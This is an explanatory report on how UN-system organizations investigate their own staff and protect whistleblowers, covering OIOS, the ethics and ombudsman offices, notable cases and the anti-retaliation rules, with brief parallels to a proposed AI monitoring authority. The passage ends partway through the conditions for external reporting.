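# Internal oversight offices and whistleblower protection in international organizations

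## How international organizations check their own staff and leaders

International organizations are bodies that states create by treaty for work that no government can do alone. The best known is the United Nations (UN), which includes a central Secretariat, funds and programmes such as the children's agency UNICEF, and specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Others include the International Criminal Court and the inspectorates that verify promises about nuclear and chemical weapons. The UN system alone employs more than 150,000 people, according to *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018), a study for the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), which reviews management across that system. As in any workforce of that size, some steal, take bribes, harass colleagues or abuse their authority. National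 police and courts can rarely step in, so each organization relies on its own investigators and ethics advisers. Employment disputes go to a special court called a staff tribunal.

These offices depend heavily on whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing in the organization they work for. *Whistleblower protection at the United Nations* (Maslen 2021), a review for the campaign group Transparency International, cites a finding by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit that whistleblowers uncover more fraud and corruption in the UN system than all other means of detection combined.

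An AI monitoring authority is a proposed international body that would verify whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI development. Its own staff would be best placed to notice if an inspector took a bribe or the head of the authority suppressed a finding. But the authority would probably have the same legal immunity as existing international organizations, so the offices staff could report to would be its own.

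### Immunity and its effect on staff

Member states grant international organizations immunity by treaty because every organization has to operate in some country, and without immunity the host government could use its courts and police to put pressure on it. The immunity covers the organization itself and what its officials do in their official role. The organization can waive it.

Maslen explains why UN staff who report wrongdoing have less recourse than employees in a country with a whistleblower law. Those employees can usually go to a regulator, the police or an elected representative if they get nowhere inside their company, and a court can punish an employer who retaliates. UN staff may have no access to such outside bodies, national courts cannot enforce penalties against a retaliator who has immunity, and there is no world parliament to take up the complaint. The organization's leaders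 decide whether to refer a case to national authorities, and even when they do, states are often reluctant to prosecute international civil servants. Experts Maslen consulted added that limits on speaking to the media continue after a staff member leaves.

An international organization controls more of its employees' lives than most employers do. *Sustaining Trust through Transitions*, the 2025 annual report of the ombudsman's office for five UN funds and programmes (UNDP, UNFPA, UNICEF, UNOPS and UN-Women), describes a country office that lost 30 per cent of its funding. Some staff there had residence rights that depended on their UN job. Others were in the middle of medical treatment or came from countries in crisis. Several had expected a payment if they lost their posts, and learned only then that their contracts gave them nothing if they left on the expiry date.

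That case concerned budget cuts, but the same terms apply to a whistleblower on a fixed-term contract. A manager who wants to remove the whistleblower can let the contract expire without dismissing them. In a survey by Cronin and Afifi, 51.3 per cent of permanent or continuing staff who had witnessed misconduct reported it, compared with 47.4 per cent of fixed-term staff and 39.3 per cent of temporary staff. Fear of losing their jobs could plausibly explain the gap, though temporary staff may also know less about where to report.

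Consultants, contractors and volunteers have even weaker protection. The Secretariat's rule against retaliation covers them, but member states are still discussing how to give non-staff personnel an affordable way to settle disputes, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Administration of justice at the United Nations* (2025). Interns and most unpaid volunteers can ask for an internal review of a decision but cannot take it to a tribunal.

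### Who does what

The names of the offices differ between organizations, but most divide the work along the lines of the UN Secretariat.

| Body | Role | In the UN Secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Executive head | Runs the organization day to day and has the last word on discipline | Secretary-General |
| Governing body | Sets policy, approves the budget, supervises the executive head | General Assembly |
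| Oversight office | Audits the organization and investigates misconduct | Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) |
| External auditor | Examines the accounts on behalf of member states | Board of Auditors |
| Ethics office | Advises staff in confidence, reviews conflicts of interest, receives complaints of retaliation | Ethics Office |
| Ombudsman | Helps staff settle workplace problems informally | UN Ombudsman and Mediation Services |
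| Staff tribunal | Rules on employment disputes | Dispute Tribunal and Appeals Tribunal |

Oversight offices conduct audits, evaluations and investigations, which outsiders often confuse. If an organization buys water pumps for villages, an auditor might check a sample of purchase files to see whether the buyers followed the rules and whether the controls would catch a mistake or a theft. An evaluator would visit the villages to find out whether the pumps delivered water and whether pumps were the right thing to buy. An investigator would start from an allegation against a person, then collect emails and interview witnesses to establish whether that person broke the rules. Auditors can therefore find missing paperwork where nobody was dishonest, and evaluators can judge a project successful even though somebody rigged its contract.

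Some organizations put all of this in one office. The *Report on the work of OIO* describes this arrangement at the International Organization for Migration, whose oversight office is also opening branches in Bangkok, Nairobi, Panama City and Vienna to bring auditors and investigators closer to field staff.

External auditors provide a separate check and report to the member states. The ACABQ, the committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets, considered 20 reports in connection with the audits for 2024, according to its *Financial reports and audited financial statements* (2025). External auditors are well placed to notice weak controls or discrepancies in the accounts, but they do not discipline anyone.

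The ethics office works mainly on prevention. In 2025 the Secretariat's office received 2,025 requests, according to the UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026). Of these, 923 were for advice and 278 concerned protection against retaliation. Nearly half of the requests for advice were about outside activities, such as second jobs and board seats. The office makes only a first assessment of retaliation complaints, and investigators take over if the evidence looks strong enough.

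Tribunals become involved late in the process and rule only on employment decisions, such as a dismissal or a lost promotion. They can order compensation or reinstatement, but staff cannot ask them to open a fraud inquiry. The United Nations has a Dispute Tribunal and, above it, an Appeals Tribunal, while many specialized agencies use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO).

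The Secretary-General holds much of the power in this arrangement. OIOS (2026) describes itself, in the same sentence, as operationally independent and as assisting the Secretary-General with internal oversight. Under the United Nations' own guidance, the Secretary-General has broad discretion over what counts as misconduct and what penalty follows. This works tolerably when the suspect is a junior official, but much less well when the suspect is the executive head or someone close to the executive head.

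The usual remedy is to give the heads of these offices fixed terms, so that the executive head cannot use renewal to reward or threaten them, and to have them report directly to the governing body. The Secretariat's Ethics Office now presents its annual report directly to the General Assembly. In 2018, however, Cronin and Afifi found only two organizations that met all the JIU's independence criteria for the heads of oversight and ethics and for the ombudsman. More than half of the oversight heads had no term limit. At the International Maritime Organization, one person ran both ethics and oversight. The two inspectors urged governing bodies to name, by 2020, a separate channel for allegations against the executive head, such as an independent oversight committee.

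### The ombudsman

An ombudsman is the only official in an organization whom staff can go to with a problem without starting a case. Four principles govern the ombudsman's work.

- *Independence* means that the ombudsman sits outside the management chain, reports directly to the executive head and alone decides how to handle each case.
- *Neutrality* means taking no side: the ombudsman is not the visitor's lawyer and does not defend management either.
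- *Confidentiality* protects both the visitor's identity and the conversation, and the ombudsman approaches others only with the visitor's consent.
- *Informality* means, in the words of the UN Ombudsman and Mediation Services, that resolution happens "outside formal complaints channels".

Taking part is voluntary at every stage, and nobody needs a supervisor's permission to visit an ombudsman. In 2025, however, the Office of the Ombudsman for the five funds and programmes met visitors who thought they needed permission, and teams whose leaders had told them to raise concerns with management first.

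A visitor talks privately with the ombudsman, sometimes for an hour and sometimes in several sessions over a few weeks. The ombudsman listens, explains the relevant rules and goes through the options, including formal ones, with the drawbacks of each. Some visitors want coaching before a hard conversation with a manager. If two people cannot face each other, the ombudsman can carry messages between them, which is known as shuttle diplomacy, or a mediator can help them reach an agreement. The Dispute Tribunal can enforce a mediated agreement between a staff member and the organization. The office does not rule on whether a decision was unlawful or a colleague was in the wrong, though some people come hoping it will.

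The features that make an ombudsman's office safe to approach also prevent it from exposing wrongdoing. It has no power to demand documents or question witnesses. If it named a suspect, it would break the visitor's confidence and stop being neutral towards the accused. It can, however, pass on a concern without names. In one case from 2025, several employees felt that their own office treated national and international staff differently, but were afraid to say so. With their consent, the ombudsman told management that a number of people shared the concern. Management agreed to include a reminder about respectful communication at a routine meeting, and the ombudsman then ran a session on civility. That may be enough for a problem of tone, but a theft would need an investigator.

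An ombudsman office can also see patterns across cases, such as the same complaint recurring in one department, and it reports these to management in general terms. Roscher (2025), in *Review of the Ombudsman and Mediation function*, a JIU study of 28 organizations, found that ten had their own internal ombudsman office. All ten write an annual report, but only five present it to the governing body. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) is among those that treat it as an internal document.

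Staff used the office more heavily than the formal route in 2023, according to Roscher's figures. Management evaluation, in the last column, is the internal review that staff must normally request before going to the Dispute Tribunal.

| Employer | Staff | Requests or cases brought to the ombudsman | Requests for management evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | 36,757 | 2,014 | 401 |
| Five funds and programmes | 30,418 | 563 | 83 |
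| UNHCR | 16,021 | 634 | 90 |

The Dispute Tribunal received 198 cases in the same year. Roscher concludes that the ombudsman saves organizations expensive litigation, but grants that the caseloads are not entirely comparable. This inference is weaker than it looks, because many people who talk to an ombudsman would never have sued. Demand is rising. The ombudsman's office for the five funds and programmes handled 712 cases in 2024 and 830 in 2025, a year of deep budget cuts. Relations with supervisors made up 24 per cent of the issues, and jobs and careers another 23 per cent. Prohibited conduct and compliance, the category closest to whistleblowing, made up 12 per cent, up from 8 per cent.

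An ombudsman's independence is less secure than the principle implies. In every organization that Roscher examined, the executive head appoints and can remove the ombudsman, and only three organizations formally involve or consult staff representatives on a removal. Four organizations, including WHO and the ILO, split the ombudsman's term into several consecutive contracts, which Roscher calls a serious impediment to independence. An ombudsman waiting for a renewal depends on the organization for continued employment, much as the staff who seek the ombudsman's help do.

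The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, has no ombudsman, despite a workforce of 3,160. A unit in its human resources department handles informal complaints instead. Roscher does not consider the unit a substitute, because it is part of management and might have to disclose what a staff member told it if the dispute reached the tribunal.

### A complaint from first report to disciplinary decision

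In a hypothetical case, a procurement officer on a one-year contract at the UN Secretariat is processing a tender for generators. Two of the three bids contain the same spelling mistakes, and a week before the deadline her section chief rewrote the specification so that only the third bidder's model fits it.

A staff member who suspects bid-rigging can seek advice before reporting it. The Ethics Office answers questions about how to report misconduct (it received 71 in 2025), and the ombudsman would explain her options without taking the matter further. In 2023 the Secretariat's leadership told managers and staff that informal resolution was the preferred first step for workplace concerns. That suits a quarrel between colleagues, but she and her chief could not settle a case of bid-rigging between themselves.

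UN rules oblige staff to report misconduct. Most people who do so tell their immediate supervisor, but the staff member in this example suspects hers. She can go instead to the head of her department, the head of human resources or directly to OIOS, and she chooses OIOS. Many of her colleagues would hesitate. In the survey by Cronin and Afifi, only 56.5 per cent fully agreed that they knew whom to tell.

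Others make the decisions from here, under the United Nations' 2017 instruction *Unsatisfactory conduct, investigations and the disciplinary process*. The United Nations' *Visualization of the investigative and disciplinary process* (2025) describes the steps and warns that the process can be lengthy. OIOS first assesses whether her report justifies an investigation, or passes that assessment to the "responsible official", usually the head of the department or mission concerned. The choice matters because that official may have approved the contract or worked with the section chief for years. According to the United Nations (2016), OIOS typically investigates serious or complex fraud itself and leaves lower-risk cases to managers or other investigative bodies. OIOS would probably investigate a rigged tender for a large sum itself.

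The investigators then gather evidence and write a report. They decide only whether the facts indicate that the section chief failed to meet his obligations as a staff member, and they do not set a penalty.

The investigators' report goes to the responsible official, who has three options according to the United Nations' *How prohibited conduct and formal complaints come about*. The official can close the case if the evidence does not establish the conduct, deal with it through managerial action, or refer it to the Office of Human Resources for possible discipline. Suppose the investigators found messages in which the section chief sent the draft specification to the winning company. The official would refer the case, and human resources would put the allegations to the section chief in writing and invite a reply. The Secretary-General or a delegate makes the final decision, and the penalty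 can range from a written censure to dismissal.

The section chief can challenge that penalty before the Dispute Tribunal and, if he loses, the Appeals Tribunal. The procurement officer cannot contest a decision to close the case, because the tribunals only hear staff about their own employment. If her contract lapses the following spring and she suspects retaliation, she has to file a separate complaint with the Ethics Office.

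Rigging a tender is also a crime in many countries, but whether a prosecutor hears of it depends largely on the organization, so the section chief may lose his job and face no further penalty. The Secretariat reports every year to member states on misconduct and on credible criminal allegations against its officials. But *Is our investigations process fit for purpose*, an article in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, notes that confidentiality mostly keeps conduct that might be criminal in a member state from reaching national authorities.

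## The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services

OIOS, which would probably investigate the rigged tender, has stronger legal protection than most of its counterparts in the UN system. Its head serves a single fixed term, and the Secretary-General needs the General Assembly's approval to appoint or dismiss them. But the Secretary-General still controls much of what the office needs to do its work, and member states control most of the rest.

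### Why member states created it

By the early 1990s the Secretariat had auditors, evaluators and a few investigators, but they answered to the administration they were checking. Peacekeeping was expanding fast and bringing large contracts. The United States, which paid the largest share of the budget, pressed hardest for change. In 1993 Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general who spent a year running the UN's administration, recommended that the organization appoint an inspector general like those in US government departments.

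Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali responded by grouping the existing units into an Office for Inspections and Investigations. American critics saw the office as weak because he had created it and could reorganize it himself. In 1994 the US Congress made part of the country's UN contribution conditional on a properly independent office. The General Assembly founded OIOS through resolution 48/218 B on 29 July 1994, the date given in OIOS's *Mission and Mandate*.

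The UN Secretary-General's *Programme budget implications of the draft resolution* (1994), prepared two weeks before the vote, put the net added cost of OIOS at only $17,400, to raise the rank of its head. OIOS would take over the staff of the existing office, which had 99 posts. The Assembly was changing the staff's legal position without adding to their number.

The draft contained these main provisions:

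- The Secretary-General appoints the head after consulting member states, and the Assembly must approve the choice. Candidates need expertise in a field such as auditing, investigations or law, and the nationality of the head should rotate.
- The head serves one term of five years, with no renewal.
- The Secretary-General can remove the head only for cause and with the Assembly's approval.
- The office can start any audit, inspection or investigation it considers necessary.
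- The Secretary-General must make its reports available to the Assembly as the office wrote them, and can add comments only separately.
- Staff must have direct and confidential access to the office, with protection against repercussions.

Some clauses protected the accused. The Secretary-General had to make sure that investigations were fair and that falsely accused staff were fully cleared.

The draft did not give investigators access to files. The Secretary-General granted it that September in the bulletin that set out how OIOS would work. OIOS staff can examine any UN record and question anyone working under the organization's authority, so an investigator could demand the section chief's emails without his department's permission. But this power comes from an instruction by the Secretary-General, who heads the organization OIOS investigates, and that instruction has less authority than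 the resolution.

The resolution also placed OIOS "under the authority of the Secretary-General", a phrase that has caused trouble since. In 1999 the UN General Assembly stressed that the office's operational independence relates to how it performs its work, and in 2013 the Assembly repeated that OIOS exercises this independence under the Secretary-General's authority. OIOS can therefore choose whom to investigate and what to conclude. It is less clear whether OIOS can also choose its own senior staff, and one of its heads later came into conflict with the Secretary-General over this.

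### The head's single term

The single term is meant to keep the Secretary-General from using renewal as a reward or a threat. In August 2024, António Guterres asked the Assembly to make an exception and extend the term of Fatoumata Ndiaye, the head of OIOS, by two years. Ndiaye, a former deputy executive director of UNICEF from Senegal, had led the office since October 2019, and her term was due to end on 24 October 2024. In his request, *Продление срока назначения заместителя Генерального секретаря по службам внутреннего надзора* (2024, Russian version), Guterres credited her with significant improvements. He also wanted her to stay to carry out the recommendations of outside experts, who were assessing the office's audit, evaluation and investigation work one function at a time. Their assessments had delayed the Assembly's five-yearly review of OIOS.

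Ndiaye was still in the post in February 2025, when OIOS (2025) published a staff chart that listed her at the top and gave no name for her deputy, an assistant secretary-general. That April, the UN General Assembly reiterated the non-renewable five-year term and asked the Secretary-General to apply the 1994 resolution fully "in future appointments" (*Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions 48/218 B, 54/244, 59/272*, 2025).

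Ndiaye's case set a bad precedent. The Secretary-General judged the performance of the person who oversees his administration, found it good and asked for her to stay. If future heads think an extension is possible, they will have a reason to go easy on the Secretary-General, who decides whether to request one. Nothing suggests that Ndiaye softened a finding to win more time, and it is reasonable to want continuity during a review.

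The search for a successor has followed the ordinary rules. *OIOS*, a vacancy notice from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs with a deadline of 28 July 2026, offered a single, non-renewable five-year term. Shortlisted candidates were to be checked for conflicts of interest and on their human rights record.

### Who pays for the office

OIOS must submit its budget proposal to the Secretary-General, who then makes his own proposal to the General Assembly. The 1994 draft required him to take account of the office's independence and its need for adequate resources, but let him and the Assembly decide the amounts.

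The Office's money comes from three sources, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025), which reviewed the proposal for 2026.

| Source | Proposed for 2026 | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular UN budget | $26.3 million | 116 |
| Other assessed contributions, mainly for peacekeeping | $34.5 million | 130 |
| Extrabudgetary funds | $15.0 million | 46 |
| Total | $75.8 million | 292 |

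OIOS's extrabudgetary funds include payments from bodies it audits, such as the refugee agency UNHCR. Companies also pay their auditors, so this is not improper in itself, but a body that pays for its own audits can influence how many it gets. An agreement that fixes the audit budget for several years would reduce this risk, because the body could not cut the money after a critical report.

The Independent Audit Advisory Committee exists partly to make it harder to pressure OIOS through its budget. The Assembly approved the committee's terms of reference in 2007 and appoints its members, who are outside experts. The committee examines the OIOS budget alongside the office's workplan and makes recommendations to the Assembly through the ACABQ, the Assembly's budget committee, so member states hear from someone other than the Secretary-General about what OIOS needs. The committee also questions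 OIOS directly. In 2025 it asked why the subjects of planned audits did not match the risks in the Secretariat's risk register, and OIOS replied that most audits would cover computer systems and data to some extent.

The committee can only advise, however, and in 2025 it did not ask for more money. OIOS had told it that the regular budget would have to cover about 131 new investigations in 2026, but that existing resources were enough to complete only 96. The audit division was five posts short even after allowing for normal vacancies. OIOS did not request extra staff for that division, and the committee endorsed the whole budget as submitted. It urged the office to put its resources into the areas of highest risk, which is sensible but does not add the capacity to complete the remaining 35 or so investigations.

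### The oil-for-food scandal and the Procurement Task Force

A dispute over money helped keep OIOS from fully examining the Oil-for-Food Programme, the subject of one of the UN's worst scandals. The programme, which began in 1996, let Iraq sell oil despite international sanctions if the proceeds went mainly to food, medicine and other approved purposes. In 2000 the head of OIOS, Dileep Nair of Singapore, wanted to conduct a broad study of the programme's vulnerability to abuse. Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, and Louise Fréchette, the Deputy Secretary-General, rejected the study as too expensive. OIOS audited parts of the programme but never carried out the broad study.

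An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, concluded in 2005 that Sevan had profited from Iraqi oil sales, which he denied. The inquiry also exposed Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer who had taken money from companies seeking UN contracts. Yakovlev pleaded guilty in a New York court. Because the contracts had nothing to do with Iraq, his case raised fears that ordinary UN purchasing might also be corrupt.

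The UN set up the Procurement Task Force inside OIOS in January 2006 to examine contracts at headquarters and in peacekeeping missions. Robert Appleton, a former US federal prosecutor who had worked on the Volcker inquiry, led its team of financial crime specialists. Its reports included one in June 2007 on two Italian suppliers, Cogim and Corimec Italiana, and one that August on procurement at UNOPS, the UN's project services agency.

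The best-known case involved Sanjaya Bahel, a senior procurement official. The UN waived his immunity, and in 2007 a federal jury in New York convicted him of helping a friend's companies win UN contracts worth about $100 million. In return, he received favourable terms on apartments in Manhattan. The case shows that an internal investigation can lead to a criminal conviction when the organization cooperates with a prosecutor.

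By mid-2007, the task force had found significant fraud or corruption in cases involving contracts worth more than $610 million in total. That figure is the full value of the contracts, many of which delivered real goods and services, and the losses were far smaller.

Some governments disliked the task force. Singapore complained that investigators had denied due process to a Singaporean assistant secretary-general. Russia, some of whose nationals had also been investigated, opposed the unit too. Both states had an interest in discrediting it, but Singapore's complaint deserved an answer. The investigators worked much as prosecutors do, while a UN official under investigation had fewer procedural safeguards than a criminal defendant. The Assembly had already asked in 1999 for rules to prevent abuse in OIOS investigations.

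The task force depended on temporary funding, and its mandate ended on 31 December 2008. The permanent investigations division of OIOS inherited its open cases, but many of the task force's specialists left. Member states could end the task force's work by letting its funding run out, without dismissing an investigator or suppressing a report. The protections in the 1994 resolution did not help because they apply to the head of the office, not its staff. They were also designed mainly to restrain the Secretary-General, while some of the pressure here came from governments in the Assembly. An AI monitoring authority would have the same weakness if its inspectors' budget depended on states they inspected.

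### Inga-Britt Ahlenius and the right to hire investigators

Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former auditor general of Sweden, led OIOS from July 2005 to July 2010 and oversaw the task force for its whole existence. She had served on the committee of experts whose report led the European Commission to resign in 1999. When the task force closed, she wanted to keep its leader, Appleton, by making him director of the permanent investigations division.

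Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, would not approve the appointment. The head of OIOS can fill most of the office's posts, but the Secretary-General makes the final decision on posts at the level of this directorship. Ban's officials objected that the shortlist contained only men, when the rules for senior posts required at least one woman. Ahlenius replied that she had run a proper competition and chosen the best candidate. Neither side gave way, and the post had no permanent holder when her term ended.

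Ahlenius left a 50-page memo attacking Ban's leadership, according to Devex's *Canadian Auditor is New Chief of UN Watchdog Office*, which reported the Assembly's approval of her successor, Carman Lapointe-Young. Ahlenius argued that her office could not be independent unless it could choose its chief investigator, and she accused Ban of undermining that independence, above all by blocking Appleton. She also accused him of trying to create a separate investigative unit under his own control.

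Ban's chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, answered that her account left out or misrepresented important facts. He said that Ban accepted the operational independence of OIOS, but that this independence did not exempt its head from the recruitment rules that applied to every other senior manager. Those rules also had a legitimate aim, since women were badly underrepresented in the UN's top posts.

Both sides could cite the Assembly. The 1994 resolution let Ahlenius's office take any action it considered necessary to fulfil its responsibilities, which seems to include hiring a chief investigator. Nambiar could point to the phrase about the Secretary-General's authority and to the Assembly's 1999 statement linking independence to the performance of the office's work. The Assembly had never made clear which prevailed in a dispute over a senior appointment.

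Her charge about motive is harder to assess. Ban may have used the dispute over the shortlist to weaken investigations, or he may have cared only about the recruitment rules. Either way, the division went without a permanent director, so a rule to protect OIOS would have to work whatever the Secretary-General's motive. The Assembly could, for example, allow the head of OIOS to make the appointment if the Secretary-General did not give written reasons for refusing it within a set time, and have an outside panel review any reasons he gave.

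Before she came to New York, Ahlenius clashed with the Swedish government over the independence of its audit office. In 2011 she published a book with the journalist Niklas Ekdal on what they called the decay of the UN under Ban. This looked like a personal campaign to her critics, but an auditor who took independence seriously might have done the same, and her background does not show whether she was right about Appleton.

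Today the hiring problem stems more from a shortage of cash. Member states have paid the UN late, so the Secretariat has restricted recruitment. A 2023 analysis found critical gaps in the number of OIOS investigators, and the Assembly approved more posts. Most of these posts were still unfilled by mid-2025 because of the hiring restrictions, according to OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025). OIOS therefore has fewer people working than the 292 posts in its proposed budget.

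Later in 2025, after this proposal, Guterres sought further savings by sending the General Assembly revised estimates under his UN80 reform programme, which aimed to cut the Secretariat's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent.

### Who sees and acts on its findings

OIOS makes recommendations but cannot discipline anyone or recover money on its own. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) reports that OIOS made 761 recommendations in its peace operations work in 2025. Of these, 400 came from investigation reports and went to the management department or the Office of Legal Affairs for "appropriate action". Both offices are part of the Secretariat and answer to the Secretary-General.

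This division of labour protects the accused because the person who gathers the evidence does not also choose the punishment. It also means that OIOS can prove a case and no action may follow. To guard against this, the 1994 draft required the office to report at least twice a year on whether managers had carried out its recommendations, and required the Secretary-General to tell the Assembly what he had done.

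The promise of unaltered reports also covers less than it seems to. Outside peace operations, OIOS issued 305 reports in the year to June 2025 and provided three of them to the Assembly. It publishes its audits and evaluations online under a 2014 resolution, but the publication rule does not cover investigation reports, which made up 235 of the 305. Since 2004 a member state has been able to request a report that the Assembly has not received, but it has to know enough about the case to ask, and the head of OIOS can edit or withhold the report to protect confidentiality or the rights of the accused.

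The cash shortage has also led OIOS to skip some of its follow-up reviews, which it normally conducts three years after an evaluation to see whether the organization carried out its recommendations and whether they worked. In one review it did complete, OIOS found that the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean had satisfactorily carried out all three recommendations.

OIOS has a mixed record on recommendations addressed to it. By mid-2025 it had closed 18 of the 22 from the outside assessment of its investigations. It had closed only three of the nine on internal audit, and the advisory committee urged it to meet a deadline of 31 December 2025 for the rest. It had completed two of the seven on evaluation, which were the most recent.

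### Investigations in 2024 and 2025

OIOS reports separately on peace operations and on everything else, and the two reports cover different twelve-month periods that overlap in early 2025.

| | Outside peace operations, July 2024 to June 2025 | Peace operations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of misconduct | 1,036 | 846 |
| Assigned for investigation | 241 (23%) | 316 (37%) |
| Referred to another UN office or organization | 508 (49%) | 292 (35%) |
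| Filed for information | 250 (24%) | 198 (23%) |
| Still under review | 37 | 40 |
| Investigations completed | 235 | 421 |

OIOS does not investigate most of the misconduct reports it receives. It refers some elsewhere because a manager can handle them better or because they concern organizations outside its remit. But a referral can defeat the purpose of going to OIOS, as it would if a procurement officer's report went back to her own department.

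Complaints of harassment and abuse of authority seem less likely than others to lead to a completed investigation. In peace operations, 25 per cent of the reports OIOS received in 2025 involved these or other kinds of "prohibited conduct". Of the investigations it completed, 6 per cent concerned sexual harassment and 10 per cent other prohibited conduct. The comparison is rough because many of the completed cases began in earlier years. Still, OIOS may be leaving many of these complaints to managers, which would be a poor arrangement when the manager is the one accused.

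Investigations outside peace operations took an average of 11.4 months, almost four months less than a year earlier. OIOS credits changes to its structure and procedures. This is a real improvement for an understaffed office, but the procurement officer's one-year contract could still expire before the investigators finish. The Government Accountability Project (2020), a US group whose lawyers represent UN whistleblowers, has asked for time limits on OIOS investigations. It also proposed letting people who complain of retaliation go to a tribunal if the Ethics Office and OIOS have given them no relief within 180 days.

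In peace operations, OIOS completed about a hundred more investigations than it opened, which should have reduced the backlog. New cases of sexual exploitation and abuse fell by 48 per cent, to 65, which may be because less abuse took place or because fewer victims came forward.

Two missions, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, accounted for 60 per cent of the completed investigations. Many cases were small and similar. In the Congo mission, 57 investigations concerned 57 staff members and 1,413 irregular medical insurance claims. OIOS established that three medical providers had helped to fabricate claims. Elsewhere, a staff member obtained $316,070 through inflated claims for education grants. Another defrauded members of the public of more than $1 million by collecting money for supposed investments in UN projects, and held meetings on UN premises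 to make the scheme look genuine.

These cases show that OIOS can catch thieves and fraudsters, but they are much weaker evidence that it can investigate the UN's most senior officials. Neither report lists a completed investigation in the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, though each lists one audit there. The Executive Office is small and may have given OIOS no reason to investigate, so the lack of completed investigations proves little. OIOS has taken on politically sensitive cases, including those of Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court.

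Allegations can also concern OIOS itself. Nair faced accusations of corruption and sexual harassment in 2004, while he was in charge of the office that would normally have investigated them. Secretary-General Kofi Annan cleared him again in 2006, after Nair had left, and expressed regret for the long period of public innuendo. Even if Annan was right, the executive head was judging the official responsible for overseeing his administration. In the year to June 2025, OIOS listed two completed investigations under its own name.

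The office reported no "inappropriate" limits on the scope of its work in either period, which is reassuring about direct interference, but a shortage of money has still limited that work. Auditors need longer than the planned three years to cover all high risks, and evaluators rely more on remote interviews and data, which makes it harder to hear from the people UN programmes are meant to help. OIOS estimated that its recommendations outside peace operations led to $4.2 million in savings and recoveries over the year. That is small beside the cost of the office, but it also leaves out any fraud that the prospect of an investigation deterred.

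## The UN rule against retaliation

Staff are less likely to report misconduct to OIOS if their managers can punish them for it. The Secretariat's main protection against this is a Secretary-General's bulletin, *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017). António Guterres issued it in January 2017, his first month as Secretary-General. He replaced it that November with a revised version, which the United Nations still lists as active on its human resources portal. The revision kept most of the procedure and extended protection to consultants and individual contractors.

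Guterres issued the bulletin on his own authority, as Boutros-Ghali did with the one that gives OIOS access to files. A later Secretary-General could weaken Guterres's bulletin in the same way, although the General Assembly would probably object.

### Who the rule protects, and for what

The rule covers staff on any type of contract, as well as interns, UN volunteers, consultants and individual contractors. The protected activities are reporting misconduct and cooperating in good faith with an authorized audit or investigation.

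A report can concern a staff member who broke the UN's rules. It can also concern an outsider, such as a contractor or a peacekeeper who is not UN staff, if the wrongdoing would be manifestly harmful to the organization. The whistleblower should normally report the misconduct to OIOS, the head of human resources, the head of the department or the official who receives reports of sexual exploitation. They must do so within six years of learning of it.

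The rule protects whistleblowers who report in good faith and have some evidence for a reasonable belief that misconduct took place, even if they turn out to be wrong. Spreading unsubstantiated rumours is not protected, and a deliberately false report is itself misconduct.

Retaliation means harming someone's job or working conditions, or threatening or recommending such harm, to punish, intimidate or injure them for engaging in a protected activity. Letting a contract lapse can therefore be retaliation if a manager does it for that reason. Managers rarely put such a reason in writing, so the outcome of a complaint depends heavily on who has to prove the motive.

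### From complaint to final decision

Suppose the procurement officer who reported her section chief for rigging a tender learns the following spring that her one-year contract will not be renewed. With her consent, OIOS could have told the Ethics Office earlier that she was at risk, and that office could have asked a senior manager to monitor how her colleagues treated her. She now has six months to ask the Ethics Office for protection.

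The Ethics Office first assesses whether she engaged in a protected activity, which she did by reporting to OIOS, and whether there is a prima facie case that this contributed to the loss of her contract. Her report need not have been the only reason. The office aims to finish within 30 days of receiving all the information it asked for. It can demand records from any part of the Secretariat, except medical files and confidential OIOS documents.

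If the Ethics Office finds no prima facie case, it tells the complainant in writing and may suggest that she contact the ombudsman. She then has 30 days to request a review by the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, which brings together the heads of the ethics offices of the Secretariat and the UN's separately run funds and programmes. The alternate chair must hear from her and the administration, and can recommend an investigation.

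If the Ethics Office finds a prima facie case, it refers the complaint to OIOS, which aims to report within 120 days. If OIOS might have a conflict of interest, the Ethics Office can recommend a different investigator, but the Secretary-General decides. The Ethics Office can also ask him to protect the officer in the meantime by suspending the disputed decision or, with her consent, moving her to another job or placing her on leave with full pay. These interim measures matter a great deal to someone on a short contract, who may have left the country by the time a favourable report arrives and would then benefit less from it.

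OIOS sends its report to the Ethics Office, which must examine the findings and supporting documents for itself. The burden of proof is now on the UN, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have let her contract lapse even if she had reported nothing, or that it did not act to punish, intimidate or injure her. In *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), Judge Margaret Tibulya of the UN Dispute Tribunal explained that this standard requires the facts to be highly probable, which is less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It would help the UN's case if management had drawn up a list of posts to cut before she made her report, but the UN would struggle if hers was the only contract to lapse and her first bad appraisal came a month after she went to OIOS.

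Even then, the Ethics Office can only recommend a remedy, such as reinstatement or a transfer away from the person who retaliated. It first sends the recommendation to the head of the department concerned, who may be the manager who let the contract lapse. If the response is unsatisfactory, it can turn to the Secretary-General, who makes the final decision. The January 2017 text gave the department head and the Secretary-General 30 days each to reply. The officer can challenge what either of them does or fails to do before the Dispute Tribunal if it directly affects her employment, but she cannot challenge the recommendation itself.

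### When a report to outsiders is protected

UN staff may not normally pass unpublished information to a government, a journalist or anyone else outside the organization without permission. Section 4 of the bulletin makes an exception, and a staff member has to meet all three of its conditions:

- The report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
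- The staff member cannot use the internal channels. This is the case if they have grounds to believe that the person they should report to would retaliate, if evidence would probably be hidden or destroyed, or if they have already reported the same information and the UN has not told them in writing, within six months, where the matter stands.
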